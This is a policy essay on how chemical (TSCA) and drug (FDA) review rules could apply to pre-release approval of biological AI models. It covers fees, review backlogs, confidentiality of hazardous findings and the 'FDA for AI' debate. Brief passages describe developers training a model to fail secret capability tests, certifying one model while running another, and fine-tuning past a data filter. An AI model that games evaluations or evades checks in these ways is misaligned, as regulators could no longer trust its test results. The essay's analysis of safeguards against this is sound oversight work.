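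The EPA's caution would be easier to defend for a biological model with open weights. Agency staff have told Engler many times that once a chemical is on the inventory, "anybody can use it for anything." He answers that nobody can build a car body from a laundry ingredient. A chemical's properties rule out most uses, but a general-purpose biological model has far fewer limits, and a user can add abilities by fine-tuning. A law should still say how likely a misuse must be before the agency may act on it. Otherwise evaluators could restrict every useful model because somebody might misuse it.

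### The fees and the drafts of 2026

Chemical review fees bring in much less than drug fees. Congress allowed the EPA to recover up to a quarter of its costs for certain work under TSCA. The Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) lists the fee for a new-chemical notice as $16,000 under the 2018 rule and $37,000 under the 2024 rule, with a discount of about 80 percent for small businesses. The EPA estimated in 2024 that the work cost $146.8 million a year. Except for one year when it charged companies for a round of reviews of existing chemicals, it collected at most $5.5 million a year from 2019 to 2024, less than 4 percent of that sum.

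The authority to collect these fees was due to expire on September 30, 2026, which gave Congress an occasion to revise the law. A House committee's draft of January 14 would have renewed the fees for 10 years and required the EPA to account for them in more detail, including how many notices it had received, how many it had reviewed and how many were still pending. A Senate committee's draft of February 26 would have renewed the fees until September 30, 2036.

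Almost everyone agreed that the EPA needed enough money, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026). They disagreed about changes to the reviews themselves. Engler's coalition asked Congress to define "reasonably foreseen" to exclude hypothetical uses and violations of other federal laws. Republican majorities had written both drafts, and Democrats raised many objections at the hearings. Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026) predicted that Congress might extend the fees without changing anything else.

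In August the trade association SOCMA (2026) published a survey in which more than 60 percent of respondents reported reviews lasting over a year and 70 percent said they had canceled projects because of delays. Companies with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so these percentages are a poor guide to the typical applicant's experience.

On September 2, President Trump signed a stopgap spending law that extended the fee authority from September 30 to December 11, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Congress put off the amendments as the midterm elections approached. In mid-November, Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026) still treated TSCA legislation as only a prospect.

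An agency that reviews biological models could not expect to fund itself through fees. Drug companies can pay high fees because a successful drug earns a lot, but many developers of biological models are university groups that give their work away. Even with the EPA's small-business discount, the twelve-person group behind the example model would owe $7,400 for each notice. Congress would have to pay for most of the work from general funds, and yearly appropriations can fall while the number of notices rises.

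### How a queue forms

None of these sources discusses biological AI models, so what follows is an extrapolation with invented figures, except where it uses the EPA's numbers. A simple rule links the size of a queue to the length of a review. If cases arrive and leave at about the same rate,

pending cases = arrivals per month × months per review.

The rule fits the EPA reasonably well. The agency received an average of 14 notices a month in the six months to March 2025 and had 427 pending at the end of that period, which implies a review time of 427 ÷ 14 ≈ 30 months. This is consistent with the reports of multi-year reviews. Exemption applications arrived at about 16 a month, with 137 pending, which implies nearly nine months for reviews that mostly have a 30-day limit.

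As an illustration, suppose that an agency for biological models receives 20 notices a month. If reviews take 30 days, it will have about 20 cases pending at any time. At 90 days it will have 60, and at 300 days 200. Now suppose that it starts with 60 pending cases and a 90-day average, and then loses staff, so that it can finish only 16 reviews a month. The queue grows by 4 cases a month and reaches 156 after two years. A developer who files at that point will wait

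156 ÷ 16 = 9.75 months,

or nearly 300 days. The evaluators spend no longer on each model than before, and the additional wait tells them nothing about whether the model is dangerous.

Replacing the lost staff would bring the agency back to 20 reviews a month, which would stop the queue from growing but leave it at 156 cases. A new notice would still wait almost eight months. To cut the queue to 60 cases within a year, the agency would have to finish 28 reviews a month, 40 percent more than its original rate. This need for extra capacity is probably why backlogs last so long, since legislators who see the queue level off may think they have already paid for enough staff.

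A backlog also grows when more notices arrive, just as it does when the agency loses staff. More notices are likely for biological AI models, since Chan and colleagues found that the number of new biological tools per year nearly doubled after 2022. If notices rose from 20 to 30 a month while the agency could still finish only 20, the backlog would grow by 120 cases a year. Congress could reduce this risk by tying the agency's budget to the number of notices.

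Sorting cases helps more than a uniform deadline. If short tests clear 16 of the 20 monthly notices in 30 days, and the other 4 go to expert teams for 300 days, the agency has

(16 × 1) + (4 × 10) = 56 cases pending,

fewer than if every model took 90 days. Most developers hear back within a month, and the few models that cause concern get much more attention. The agency would need to protect the staff of the slower track, however. In August 2025 the EPA (2025) announced that it had completed risk assessments for 106 low-volume exemptions in two months. Bergeson & Campbell report that the queue of full premanufacture notices grew by about 20 in that same fiscal year. The effort on exemptions may have come partly at the expense of the larger cases.

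### What 30, 90 or 300 days would mean for a model

A 30-day review would delay the university group very little. It could run the compulsory tests while it wrote the paper and file its notice when the manuscript was ready. Peer review at a journal commonly takes months, so even a 90-day review would end in time if the group had planned to release the weights on publication.

Biologists, however, often post a preprint before peer review and release the model alongside it, so a 90-day review would delay them significantly. It would also have delayed the other scientists who fine-tuned Evo within weeks of its release. But the delay happens only once per release, and a group could publish its preprint on time and add the model weights later. The delay seems acceptable for a model that might have a capability of concern, but too long for one that plainly does not.

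A 300-day review would start to affect which models people build. It would take up about a sixth of a five-year doctorate, and a student who needed the release to finish a thesis would choose another project. A group abroad might also post a similar model during the review, in which case the American group's wait would have achieved nothing. This could happen often, because many biological models come from outside the United States. Engler describes chemical companies that launch their products in other countries instead, even in the European Union, despite the data that REACH requires. A research group could similarly let a foreign partner release the weights.

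The delay also adds up if each version needs its own review. A group that improved its model four times, and waited 90 days for each review before starting on the next version, would spend almost a year waiting. Exempting small changes would therefore speed up research more than shortening the deadline by a few weeks.

### When the agency says nothing

However well Congress funds the agency, it will miss some deadlines, and the default rule then decides the outcome. Who bears the error depends on what the agency would have found if it had finished:

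| Default rule | If the agency would have cleared the model | If the agency would have restricted it |
|---|---|---|
| Release on silence | Nobody loses | The public bears the risk |
| Wait on silence | The developer and future users lose time | The wait prevents harm |

Release on silence gives officials a reason to review a model before day 91, when it would be released anyway. But the rule fails when the agency is busiest. With 156 cases pending and a 90-day limit, most models would be released before anyone had tested them, and developers would have little reason to file a careful notice or answer questions promptly.

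Requiring developers to wait until the agency decides encourages them to send a complete notice, provided that a good one speeds up the decision. But the agency suffers little from being late. Delay often hurts the model's would-be users most, and they may not know that the model exists. An agency that dislikes a model can also avoid deciding, which leaves the developer with no refusal to appeal. Congress could treat silence after, say, 180 days as a refusal so that the developer could go to court, but this would help only developers with lawyers. Engler says that even chemical companies are reluctant to sue over a product that hasn't earned anything yet.

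The two errors also differ greatly in size. Suppose that an extra seven months of waiting costs science and industry $10 million for each model, and that a pandemic would cost $1 trillion. Releasing an unreviewed model would be worthwhile only if its chance of causing a pandemic were below

$10 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

Many models are surely below that, including nearly all those trained only on plant genomes. The agency could identify most of them in advance and exempt them from the wait. Nobody could say with confidence that the chance is that low for a model that evaluators have flagged but not finished testing.

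The default when a review deadline passes should depend on whether the release can be reversed. The developer could open an access service to vetted users, which the agency could order closed if it later found a problem, but would still have to wait before posting the weights. The university group may not have the money to run such a service, but it could share its weights with named laboratories under the research exemption. The public would bear a small risk that the agency could still limit, and the developer would get some use from the model while it waited.

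The agency would still need a reason to finish its reviews. An easy way to provide one would be a requirement like the one in the House draft, under which the EPA would report how many notices it has received, reviewed and left pending. For biological models, the agency should also publish how long each case has waited and whether its own staff or the developer is responsible for the delay. About a third of the chemical notices pending in April 2025 were waiting on the company, and without that breakdown it is hard for Congress to tell whether more reviewers would help.

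## Confidential business information, 1976 to 2026

A company that submits a product for review has to give the agency information that its rivals would like to have. Companies would put less in their filings if officials published everything, but doctors, neighbors and other scientists need some of that information to check the agency's decisions. Congress has set different disclosure rules for chemicals and drugs, though both sets of rules mainly protect information that a competitor could profit from. With biological models, publishing a test result may do more damage than publishing a trade secret.

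### Secrecy under the 1976 law

Under the original TSCA, a company could keep information secret simply by marking it as confidential when it filed a notice, usually without giving reasons. The EPA then protected the information unless the company withdrew the claim or the agency's lawyers ruled against it. Claims did not expire. The EPA told GAO in 2005 that about 95 percent of premanufacture notices contained some information claimed as confidential.

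An EPA study in 1992 found extensive problems with inappropriate confidentiality claims, but the agency said it lacked the resources to challenge many of them. It challenged about 14 a year, mostly claims over health and safety studies of chemicals already in use, and companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged. The EPA probably picked the weakest claims, so this doesn't prove that most claims were unjustified. The agency had received 32,000 new-chemical notices in 26 years, or roughly 1,200 a year. Even if every challenge had concerned a new chemical, the EPA would have challenged only one claim for about every 80 notices that contained one.

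Federal officials and their contractors could see the confidential material, but state regulators and foreign governments generally could not. In one study, the EPA and chemical companies cooperated with Illinois regulators, who used toxicity data filed under TSCA to identify substances that belonged in the state's emergency plans. The regulators also found companies that had reported information to the EPA but had apparently failed to report it to the state as its rules required. GAO also noted that few states had pressed for access in the years before its report, so it is unclear how many were hindered by the lack of it.

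Even before the 2016 amendments, the law exempted health and safety studies from its ban on disclosure (U.S. Code, 2005). Companies got around this by claiming the chemical's identity as confidential, and the EPA then published the results under a generic name. Creager concludes that this made the published data "of little use". A worker could read that a certain type of solvent had damaged the livers of rats without knowing whether it was the one used in the factory.

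Lawyers still disagree about whether Congress intended the disclosure of studies to include confidential chemical identities. Duvall (2018), writing from the industry's side, argues that the legislative history shows Congress meant to disclose the studies but protect the identities. The EPA's regulations treat the identity as part of the study, according to the agency's *Frequent Questions about TSCA CBI*. The current statute forbids releasing a molecular structure from a study if it would reveal how a company makes or processes the chemical. That seems to fit the EPA's reading better, because many structures would not reveal this.

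### What Congress changed in 2016

The 2016 amendments made secrecy harder to claim and to keep. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a company must state that it has taken reasonable measures to protect the information, that no other federal law requires its disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and that rivals could not readily discover it through reverse engineering. A company official must certify that the statement is true.

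Companies must also give reasons for most confidentiality claims. The EPA asks for specific facts and does not accept a bare assertion that the company would lose money. It must review every claim to keep secret the identity of a chemical on the market within 90 days. It must also review at least a quarter of the other claims that need reasons, which it does by checking every fourth submission.

The law lets companies keep several kinds of information secret without giving reasons and beyond the ten-year limit. These include manufacturing processes, sales information, suppliers and customers, the full composition of mixtures, specific uses, production volumes, and the identity of a chemical that is not yet on sale. Permanent secrecy makes sense for a manufacturing process but is harder to defend for uses and volumes, which outsiders need to estimate exposure. The EPA may, however, publish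 general descriptions of uses and combined or approximate volumes.

More people can now see the confidential material. State, local and tribal governments can obtain it to enforce a law if they have an agreement with the EPA to protect it. A doctor or nurse treating a patient can get it by explaining the need in writing and signing a confidentiality agreement. In an emergency, first responders and poison control staff can get it immediately and do any paperwork later.

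The reviews suggest that many confidentiality claims were weak. By April 2025, the EPA had made final decisions in 10,693 cases, according to its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. It approved every claim it reviewed in 61 percent of cases, denied every claim in 28 percent, and split its decision in the rest. Some denials may reflect missing paperwork rather than weak justifications. Still, a system that challenged 14 claims a year must have left many unjustified claims in place.

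The EPA has to publish its decisions, but it does not always explain them. The environmental group EDF examined an earlier batch and found that the agency had justified 608 approvals with the same sentence, which said only that the company had met the legal requirements. An agency that reviews biological models would be under even more pressure to leave out its reasons, because the details of a decision may be dangerous to publish.

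### The first expiries

The first ten-year claims reached their limit on June 22, 2026. Under the procedure in the EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026), the agency must warn a company at least 60 days before a claim expires. To request an extension of up to ten years, the company must submit its reasons at least 30 days before the claim expires. Congress set no limit on the number of extensions. If the company misses the deadline, the EPA may publish the information without further notice.

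EPA (2026) released its first list of expiring confidentiality claims on April 24, covering those due to expire by July 31. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Releases List of Expiring CBI Claims Under TSCA* called the timely release a promising sign. When EPA added the August claims on May 29, the lists were still inaccurate because they included submissions that do not expire, which the agency was working to remove. According to Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*, companies found it hard to track old claims after staff had left and wanted EPA to consider grouping claims by chemical instead of by submission. In June, a law firm's update in National Law Review (2026) confirmed that claims had begun to expire.

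The EPA can review just a quarter of some new confidentiality claims, but it must review every request to extend a claim past its expiry date, according to its slides for companies, *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). If the EPA sends a warning late or does not finish a review in time, the information stays secret until the agency catches up. A backlog would therefore prolong secrecy, and the company that benefits would have no reason to complain.

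This is a real possibility, since the EPA has already fallen behind on similar work. In 2024 it completed initial reviews of confidentiality claims for the identities of 1,395 chemicals in use, but sent out only 254 final decisions because of computer problems.

### Trade secrets and public reviews at the FDA

Drug law distinguishes more clearly between manufacturing secrets and the evidence behind an approval. The FDA may not reveal a company's secret manufacturing methods, and before approval it generally will not confirm that an application exists unless the company has made it public. But once the agency approves a drug with a new active ingredient, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gives it 30 days to post its review documents online, with trade secrets removed. Doctors can then read why the reviewers approved the drug and what concerns they had. The AI Now Institute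 counts this among the FDA's main lessons for AI, noting that companies must submit "troves of internal documentation", which the agency reformats for the public.

The 2007 law also requires companies to register most drug trials beyond Phase 1 in a public database within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They usually have to post the results within a year of completing the trial, but they can delay this if the FDA has not yet approved the drug. Registration makes it harder for a company to run five trials and mention only the two that went well, because anyone can see that the other three took place.

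An agency for biological models could borrow this idea by having developers register their tests for capabilities of concern before running them, so that they could not quietly drop a bad result. The one change would be that the public register would show only that a developer had begun and finished a set of tests, because a title such as "fine-tuning for immune escape in influenza" might give someone the idea of trying it.

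### Three kinds of information in a model dossier

Neither the chemicals law nor the drug law covers AI models, so the following classification is an extrapolation. A developer's dossier, together with the agency's own findings, would contain three kinds of information:

- **Commercially sensitive:** the weights, the training recipe (the code, settings and order in which the model saw the data), and any private data.
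- **Hazardous if published:** which dangerous tasks the model can perform, how evaluators got it to perform them, the test items, and any dangerous outputs.
- **Needed by the public:** that a review took place, which model it covered, what the agency decided, and what conditions it imposed.

TSCA's rules would mostly work for the commercial material. A training recipe is much like a manufacturing process, and the agency could keep the details secret while publishing a general description. That description would have to be fairly good, because the AI Now Institute argues that whoever evaluates a product built on a base model needs clear documentation of the model, including its training data. TSCA's ten-year term is too long for most of these secrets, because a recipe from 2016 would have little commercial value in 2026. A renewable three-year term would probably be enough.

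Confidentiality claims for model weights should not expire. If a claim lapsed and the agency published the file, the government would be releasing a model whose open release it might once have refused to allow. An agency with copies of many models would also be a target for thieves. To reduce that risk, it could run its tests on the developer's servers, or delete its copy after testing and keep only the file's digital fingerprint.

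TSCA shows that the public can't use a review result without knowing what was reviewed. A notice that the agency has cleared "a protein language model" would repeat the mistake of listing chemicals under generic names. The public record should give the model's name, version and fingerprint, so that a biologist who downloads the weights can check that they are the ones the agency reviewed. It should also say how many evaluators worked on the model, for how long, and whether they tried fine-tuning it. These details would let readers judge how thorough the review was without revealing how to misuse the model.

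### Why trade-secret rules do not cover hazards

Suppose evaluators report that a model can suggest mutations that would help a virus escape a vaccine. Of the documents in the review file, their report would be the closest to a health and safety study. If Congress copied TSCA's confidentiality rules, the report would therefore have less protection from disclosure than the developer's sales forecasts.

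TSCA's secrecy rules also depend on the filer. The EPA protects only information that a company claims as confidential, and the company has to state that disclosure would probably harm its competitive position. A university that wanted to publish the vaccine result would make no claim and could not honestly sign that statement. Even if it did sign, it could still publish the result, because the rules bind only the agency and any filer may publish its own trade secrets.

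When the EPA bans a chemical, the law presumes that most confidential business information about it loses protection, since the company no longer has a market to defend. The same rule would cause problems for biological models, because if an agency refuses to allow a model's release, the details of what it can do need more protection than before.

The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, would also do little as it stands to help an agency withhold hazardous findings. TSCA relies on that Act's exemption for trade secrets and commercial information, and prevents the EPA from using a separate exemption for material that another statute protects. A law on biological models should instead name hazardous findings as protected, so that the agency can withhold them whether or not they have commercial value.

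The agency should decide whether to restrict a finding on security grounds, regardless of the developer's wishes. The restriction would also have to bind the developer. This is legally difficult because an order that forbids scientists to publish their own results is a prior restraint on speech, which American courts rarely allow. The AI Now Institute lists First Amendment challenges among the open questions for any pre-release review.

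A contract would be safer than an order. Developers could agree not to publish hazardous details in return for the agency's test items or access to restricted data. Some proposals would similarly limit who can obtain the most sensitive pathogen data. But a contract would not bind a scientist who discovered the danger alone and needed nothing from the agency.

Officials might also overuse the new category. Companies claimed secrecy in 95 percent of chemical notices because it was easy, and an agency could just as easily label a file hazardous to hide a weak test or an embarrassing mistake. The 2016 reforms offer a good remedy. Officials should have to give written reasons for each restriction, an independent panel should check a sample, and the agency should reconsider every restriction after two years. If the agency misses that deadline, the material should stay secret because publication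 cannot be undone, but the agency should have to report how many reviews are overdue.

Test items need secrecy for another reason. A developer who has seen them could train the model to fail them. The agency can guard against this while still showing developers what to expect. Say it has 200 harmless practice tasks of similar difficulty, publishes 50 chosen at random, and keeps the other 150 secret. If a model solves 10 percent of the published tasks and 40 percent of the secret ones, the gap of 30 percentage points has a standard error of

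√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 points.

A gap five times its standard error is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the agency would have good reason to ask how the developer trained the model. The general methods and pass marks should be public in any case, because developers need to see a standard to prepare for it. The federal framework for testing AI models is unpublished and already has this drawback.

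### Academic developers

University groups would make few claims of commercial confidentiality, since they normally publish their methods and often their weights. The agency would therefore avoid much of the work the EPA does to review such claims. Other scientists could also check most academic dossiers easily, because they could read the training code and data sources.

Academics are rewarded for publishing the kinds of findings that may be hazardous. Suppose a doctoral student finds that fine-tuning defeats a model's data filter. Publishing the result would help safety because other developers would learn that their filters are weak, but the full methods section would also give readers instructions for defeating the filter.

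In most cases the student could publish the main finding, that fine-tuning defeated the filter, and roughly how well it worked, while the agency kept the data, the exact steps and the outputs. Other researchers could apply to see the withheld material. The agency could also issue a dated, citable record of it, so that the student gets credit for the whole experiment. Some scientists would object that a result nobody can freely repeat is not properly scientific, and they would be partly right. These restrictions are tolerable only if they affect few papers, so the agency should limit them to work on capabilities of concern.

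A rule that took effect when the developer filed for release would come too late if the findings were already in a preprint. The agency could use the brief notice before training to ask whether the developer plans to test for capabilities of concern. If so, they could agree in advance on which details to withhold.

### What outside reviewers need to see

Secrecy makes outside checks more important, since the public cannot judge the evidence itself. An outside reviewer of a safety decision would need:

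- use of the model on a secure server, with enough queries to repeat the main tests and permission to try new ones;
- a full description of the training data and any filters;
- the test items, the raw results and a record of failed attempts;
- the methods that evaluators used to draw out the model's abilities, including any fine-tuning;
- the agency's written reasons for its decision.

Reviewers would not usually need a copy of the weights or the exact training recipe. This helps because the best-qualified reviewers may work for a competitor. TSCA already lets the EPA share confidential information with contractors when their work requires it, on conditions the agency sets. The same approach would suit independent testers.

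Other outsiders need specific warnings instead of the whole file. If a model can design a dangerous protein that the usual screening software misses, the companies that make synthetic DNA need to know so they can improve the software. Vaccine developers and public health laboratories might need similar warnings. TSCA's rule for doctors is a sensible model. It requires the recipient to explain the need in writing, sign a confidentiality agreement, and use the information only for that need.

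### Sorting the example model's file

The university group behind the example model wants to publish almost everything. The company that fine-tuned its weights on restricted viral data wants to publish almost nothing. In this worked illustration, their files would divide as follows:

| Item | University's example model | Company's fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Name, fingerprint, decision and conditions | Public | Public if the company releases the model |
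| Training code and settings | Public, by the group's choice | Secret for commercial reasons |
| Training data | Public | General description public, viral data restricted on security grounds |
| Weights | Withheld during the review, then public if cleared | Secret for both reasons, with no expiry |
| Accuracy on the intended uses | Public | Secret until release, then public |
| Details of tests for capabilities of concern | Restricted on security grounds | Restricted on security grounds |

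A company has a fair argument for keeping the existence of an in-house model secret, since disclosure would reveal its research plans and might attract thieves. The FDA generally keeps unapproved applications confidential, and the same rule would work here. The reviewing agency could include such models in its yearly totals without naming them.

Officials should restrict a fact only if keeping it secret would make misuse harder. Hiding the university's filter for human viruses would achieve nothing. Disclosing it might tell an attacker what to put back, but the developers of Evo 2 have already described the same precaution.

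The hardest problem arises when the agency bases a decision about one developer on another's secrets. Suppose the university group trains a larger successor and applies to post its weights. The agency knows from the company's file that a few days of fine-tuning gave the original model a dangerous ability, so it refuses. The group is entitled to know why, but the reason is the company's commercial secret and is itself hazardous information.

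TSCA allows the EPA to disclose confidential information that is relevant to a proceeding, as long as it protects the secret as far as it can without impairing the proceeding. Under a similar rule, the agency reviewing the model could show the evidence to one or two members of the university group, under a confidentiality agreement and without naming the company. Those members could then challenge the evidence or propose a safer form of release. In public, the agency would say only that it had refused open release because fine-tuning could produce a capability of concern.

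## The debate over an approval agency for AI, 2023 to 2026

The proposal to review algorithms the way drugs are reviewed goes back at least to 2017, when the lawyer Andrew Tutt published "An FDA for Algorithms". In May 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology, recommended to a Senate subcommittee an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the same subcommittee that he would create an agency to license the most capable systems, set tests that a model must pass, and require independent audits. The AI Now Institute collected many such statements and also quoted two opponents, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who called licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation".

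The FDA was mostly a metaphor in these early statements. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked what an FDA-style system for AI would require in practice. They and the others in this debate write about general-purpose AI, so the comparisons below with biological models are extrapolations. The costs given for the example model are invented.

### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell use the definition of approval regulation in Carpenter's essay, which requires both mandatory testing and a veto. Executive Order 14110 lacked a veto and the 1976 chemicals law lacked routine testing, so neither qualifies. The *Science* proposal for biological models qualifies because, after an independent evaluation, officials would decide whether a model could be released.

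The regulator's testing rules and the approval requirement also reinforce each other. A firm follows the rules because it needs the approval, and the regulator can defend a refusal by pointing to the test results.

Pre-market approval works for drugs under conditions that are easy to overlook. Officials can identify the product and its maker. They know most of the ways a drug can hurt people and have statistical methods for measuring those harms. They can tell when a trial is taking place, and a company can hardly sell a new drug in secret when insurers pay only for listed products. There are few enough firms to oversee, and doctors help enforce the rules. Regulation created some of these conditions, so Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval could never work for AI.

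### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug is a particular molecule, so the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients who took it. An AI model is less fixed, because users can fine-tune it or add software that makes it more capable. Nobody has a clear measure of which models are risky enough to regulate, either. Deciding which to regulate is easier for biological models, because a law can define them by their training data and list a few abilities that matter. But modified versions are as much of a problem as they are for language models. An agency could learn little about the company's fine-tuned version from a year of safe use of the university group's example model.

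The possible harms are also uncertain. Economists call uncertainty Knightian when people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may involve a worse kind, in which nobody can list all the possible events. Regulators then tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that could happen. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, officials ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

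Biological models have a much shorter list of possible dangers than language models, which might contribute to fraud, cyberattacks, propaganda and weapons. Evaluators can name the main ones, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or escapes a vaccine. The probabilities are no easier to estimate, however, since there is no record of pandemics caused by AI designs. An evaluator who tests only for known pathogens could also miss new dangers, because these models can propose sequences that do not occur in nature.

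A drug mainly endangers the people who take it, so an unapproved drug sold abroad mainly endangers patients there. Carpenter and Ezell warn that harms from AI could spread much more widely, so a strict national rule would protect people less if developers could work somewhere with weaker rules. This objection is stronger for biological models because their worst harm is contagious, and a model posted in one country could lead to an outbreak in all of them. American approval would still be useful because so many of the leading models have American developers, but it would need foreign partners sooner than drug approval did.

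Countries do not always compete by lowering their requirements. European drug regulators once required less rigorous experiments and less complete data than the FDA did. They later moved toward the American standard, and many observers now consider them stricter than the FDA.

The last problem is monitoring developers. A regulator might not know that a laboratory exists, might see only some of its tests, or might approve a model and never see the modified version. Banks are much easier to monitor, partly because government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even the FDA struggles to enforce testing after it has approved a drug. By 2013, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised for drugs approved in 2008.

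This objection is weak for the largest language models but very strong for biological models. Training a frontier model requires a huge data center, which officials can find, but the company in the example could fine-tune its biological model on one processor in 12 days. Most biological developers work at universities, which have an advantage over start-ups because they already employ people to oversee hazardous research, though those people would need training in AI.

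### What could still work

Carpenter and Ezell name two main obstacles: enforcing the rules, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They would not wait for perfect solutions to either. Officials could use lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, to learn how to define models and which tests are informative. Drug regulation developed in a similar way over most of a century, partly because pharmacology and statistics improved at the same time.

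One of the FDA's later methods looks useful for testing biological models. The agency now approves many drugs on surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements used in place of the outcome of interest, such as tumor shrinkage in place of longer survival. A test of a biological model could similarly use a harmless laboratory task in place of making a pathogen. But researchers can later check whether patients whose tumors shrank lived longer, while the corresponding check for a biological model could risk a pandemic, so nobody should run it.

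Carpenter and Ezell admit that gradual learning could fail if the most severe harm comes early. That risk is more worrying for biological models than for most uses of language models, where a regulator can learn from many small failures. A sensible compromise would be to start by requiring registration for most biological models and full approval before release for the few trained on sensitive data.

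### A certification scheme in five phases

*Certified Safe* (2024) gives a much more detailed plan, modeled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. An invented Federal AI Administration would review any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10^26 operations. No known model had reached that level when the report came out. The process has five phases:

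| Phase | What the developer does | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Reports how much computation it plans to use | Whether the project needs certification |
| Before training | Describes the model, predicts its abilities at set points in training, and shows that its data centers are secure | Whether training may begin |
| Training | Tests the model at those points and plans its safety experiments | Which requirements the model must meet, and whether the plan would prove that it meets them |
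| Compliance | Runs the experiments and argues that the model meets each requirement | Whether to allow deployment, and on what conditions |
| After deployment | Repeats tests and reports incidents | Whether to suspend or revoke the certificate |

The predictions would give a developer a reason to study its model carefully. The agency could order a pause if a model already matched the best existing systems a third of the way through training, so a developer that predicted too little would risk a delay. If it predicted too much, it would have to pay for unnecessary security. The agency would also have full access to the finished model and would repeat a sample of the developer's experiments.

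*Certified Safe* grades the difficulties as "shallow", "blurry" or "deep". The three shallow ones are secret training, an industry with too many firms, and the burden on small developers. It calls them shallow largely because frontier training is so expensive that few firms can do it and none can easily hide it. Small groups train capable biological models cheaply, so none of the three difficulties would be shallow for those models.

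Not all of the deep difficulties ease for biological models. A complete list of requirements should be easier to write because the harms are more specific. But a firm could still get one model certified and secretly run a different one. The file's digital fingerprint would reveal the switch if the weights are open, but users of a hosted model, whether language or biological, have to trust the company.

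A third deep difficulty is that a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. *Certified Safe* cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, while computing performance per dollar doubles about every two years. Together these make a given capability about four times cheaper each year. A model that cost $150 million in 2024 would cost

$150 million ÷ 4^4 ≈ $590,000

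in 2028, which is roughly in line with the report's figure of $1 million. The report expects the cost to fall below $100,000 before 2030. An agency that kept the old capabilities under review would then be regulating anyone with a few chips.

Biological models are already close to that point. Training the example model takes about 58,000 hours on the processor that could complete the company's fine-tuning in 12 days. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs about $117,000. A five-phase process with its own oversight board would be absurd for most models at that price. For models trained on sensitive data, the security check before training and the agency's right to repeat tests would still be worth keeping.

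### Approval as a source of information

The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and recommends asking which FDA powers would help at which stage of AI development. The memo records a discussion among experts who did not always agree. It favors approval for finished applications, and suggests that financial regulators' methods for handling systemic risk may be more useful for base models, which other developers adapt.

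A biological base model such as the example model falls between the two. It has many possible uses, but a reviewer does not have to imagine every possible harm to society. The memo's objection to approving base models is therefore weaker for a biological model than for a general language model.

The memo's main argument is that approval produces information as well as safer products, as it did for drugs. The AI Now Institute thinks that similar documentation rules would improve oversight of AI even without a veto, since the records would help officials enforce other laws later. This argument is good when applied to large AI companies, which disclose little about how they train their models, but weaker for academic biologists, who usually publish their methods and data sources already. Biologists seldom publish evidence about capabilities of concern, however. Requiring approval would give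 them a reason to collect it, although much of it would have to stay confidential.

The institute also warns that a new approval agency could settle into "check-box certification", in which firms complete a list of tests and nobody asks whether the tests matter. It worries about user fees too, because the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies that pay them. Fees would put less pressure on an agency in biology, where most developers could not pay enough to gain influence.

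The Ada Lovelace Institute treats its proposed approval gate as one part of continuous oversight. Its report on the FDA describes inspections of company records, a central register of incidents, identifiers for medical devices, and reviews of new safety data every 6 to 12 months after approval. Identifiers would work well for biological models, as the fingerprint does. An incident register would work less well for them than for chatbots, because someone who used a model to design a pathogen would not report it. DNA suppliers might notice a suspicious order, but they often could not tell which model produced the sequence.

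### The case against approval

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* presents the opposing case, in response to a 2026 remark by the White House adviser Kevin Hassett that officials might want AI models "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The essay begins with beta blockers, a class of heart medicine. The FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. Delays to these drugs caused thousands of deaths a year, according to estimates the essay cites. Officials are rarely blamed when patients die waiting for a drug, though they are blamed when an approved drug hurts someone.

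The essay adds that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, whereas an AI model may be out of date in 10 to 15 months. But much of the time for a drug is spent on laboratory work and clinical trials. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA's median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, and most experiments on models are much faster than a clinical trial. These points only partly answer the objection, because the FDA requires many of those trials, and Carpenter and Ezell agree that testing costs firms more than the approval decision.

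Delaying one biological model would do less damage than delaying a language model that millions of people use at work. It would not slow the whole economy, which is the essay's concern about frontier models. But biological models help to find medicines, so the comparison with beta blockers fits them especially well. If an agency held back a good vaccine-design model for a year, people could die because of the delay, and nobody would be able to identify them.

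The essay also argues that approval favors large firms because they can hire lawyers and wait for a decision, which start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers often cannot do. *Certified Safe* replies that few small firms would meet its threshold and that subsidies could help those that did. This reply is reasonable for frontier language models, though *Certified Safe* concedes that companies with more products tend to get faster approvals.

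The objection is far stronger for biological models. If each team costs roughly $25,000, testing the example model with 30 teams and a control group of 30 more would cost $1.5 million. That is 1 percent of the cost of a $150 million language model, but about 13 times the cost of the example model. Almost no academic group could afford it. The best reply is to require such trials only for models with a clear warning sign, and to pay for them with public money.

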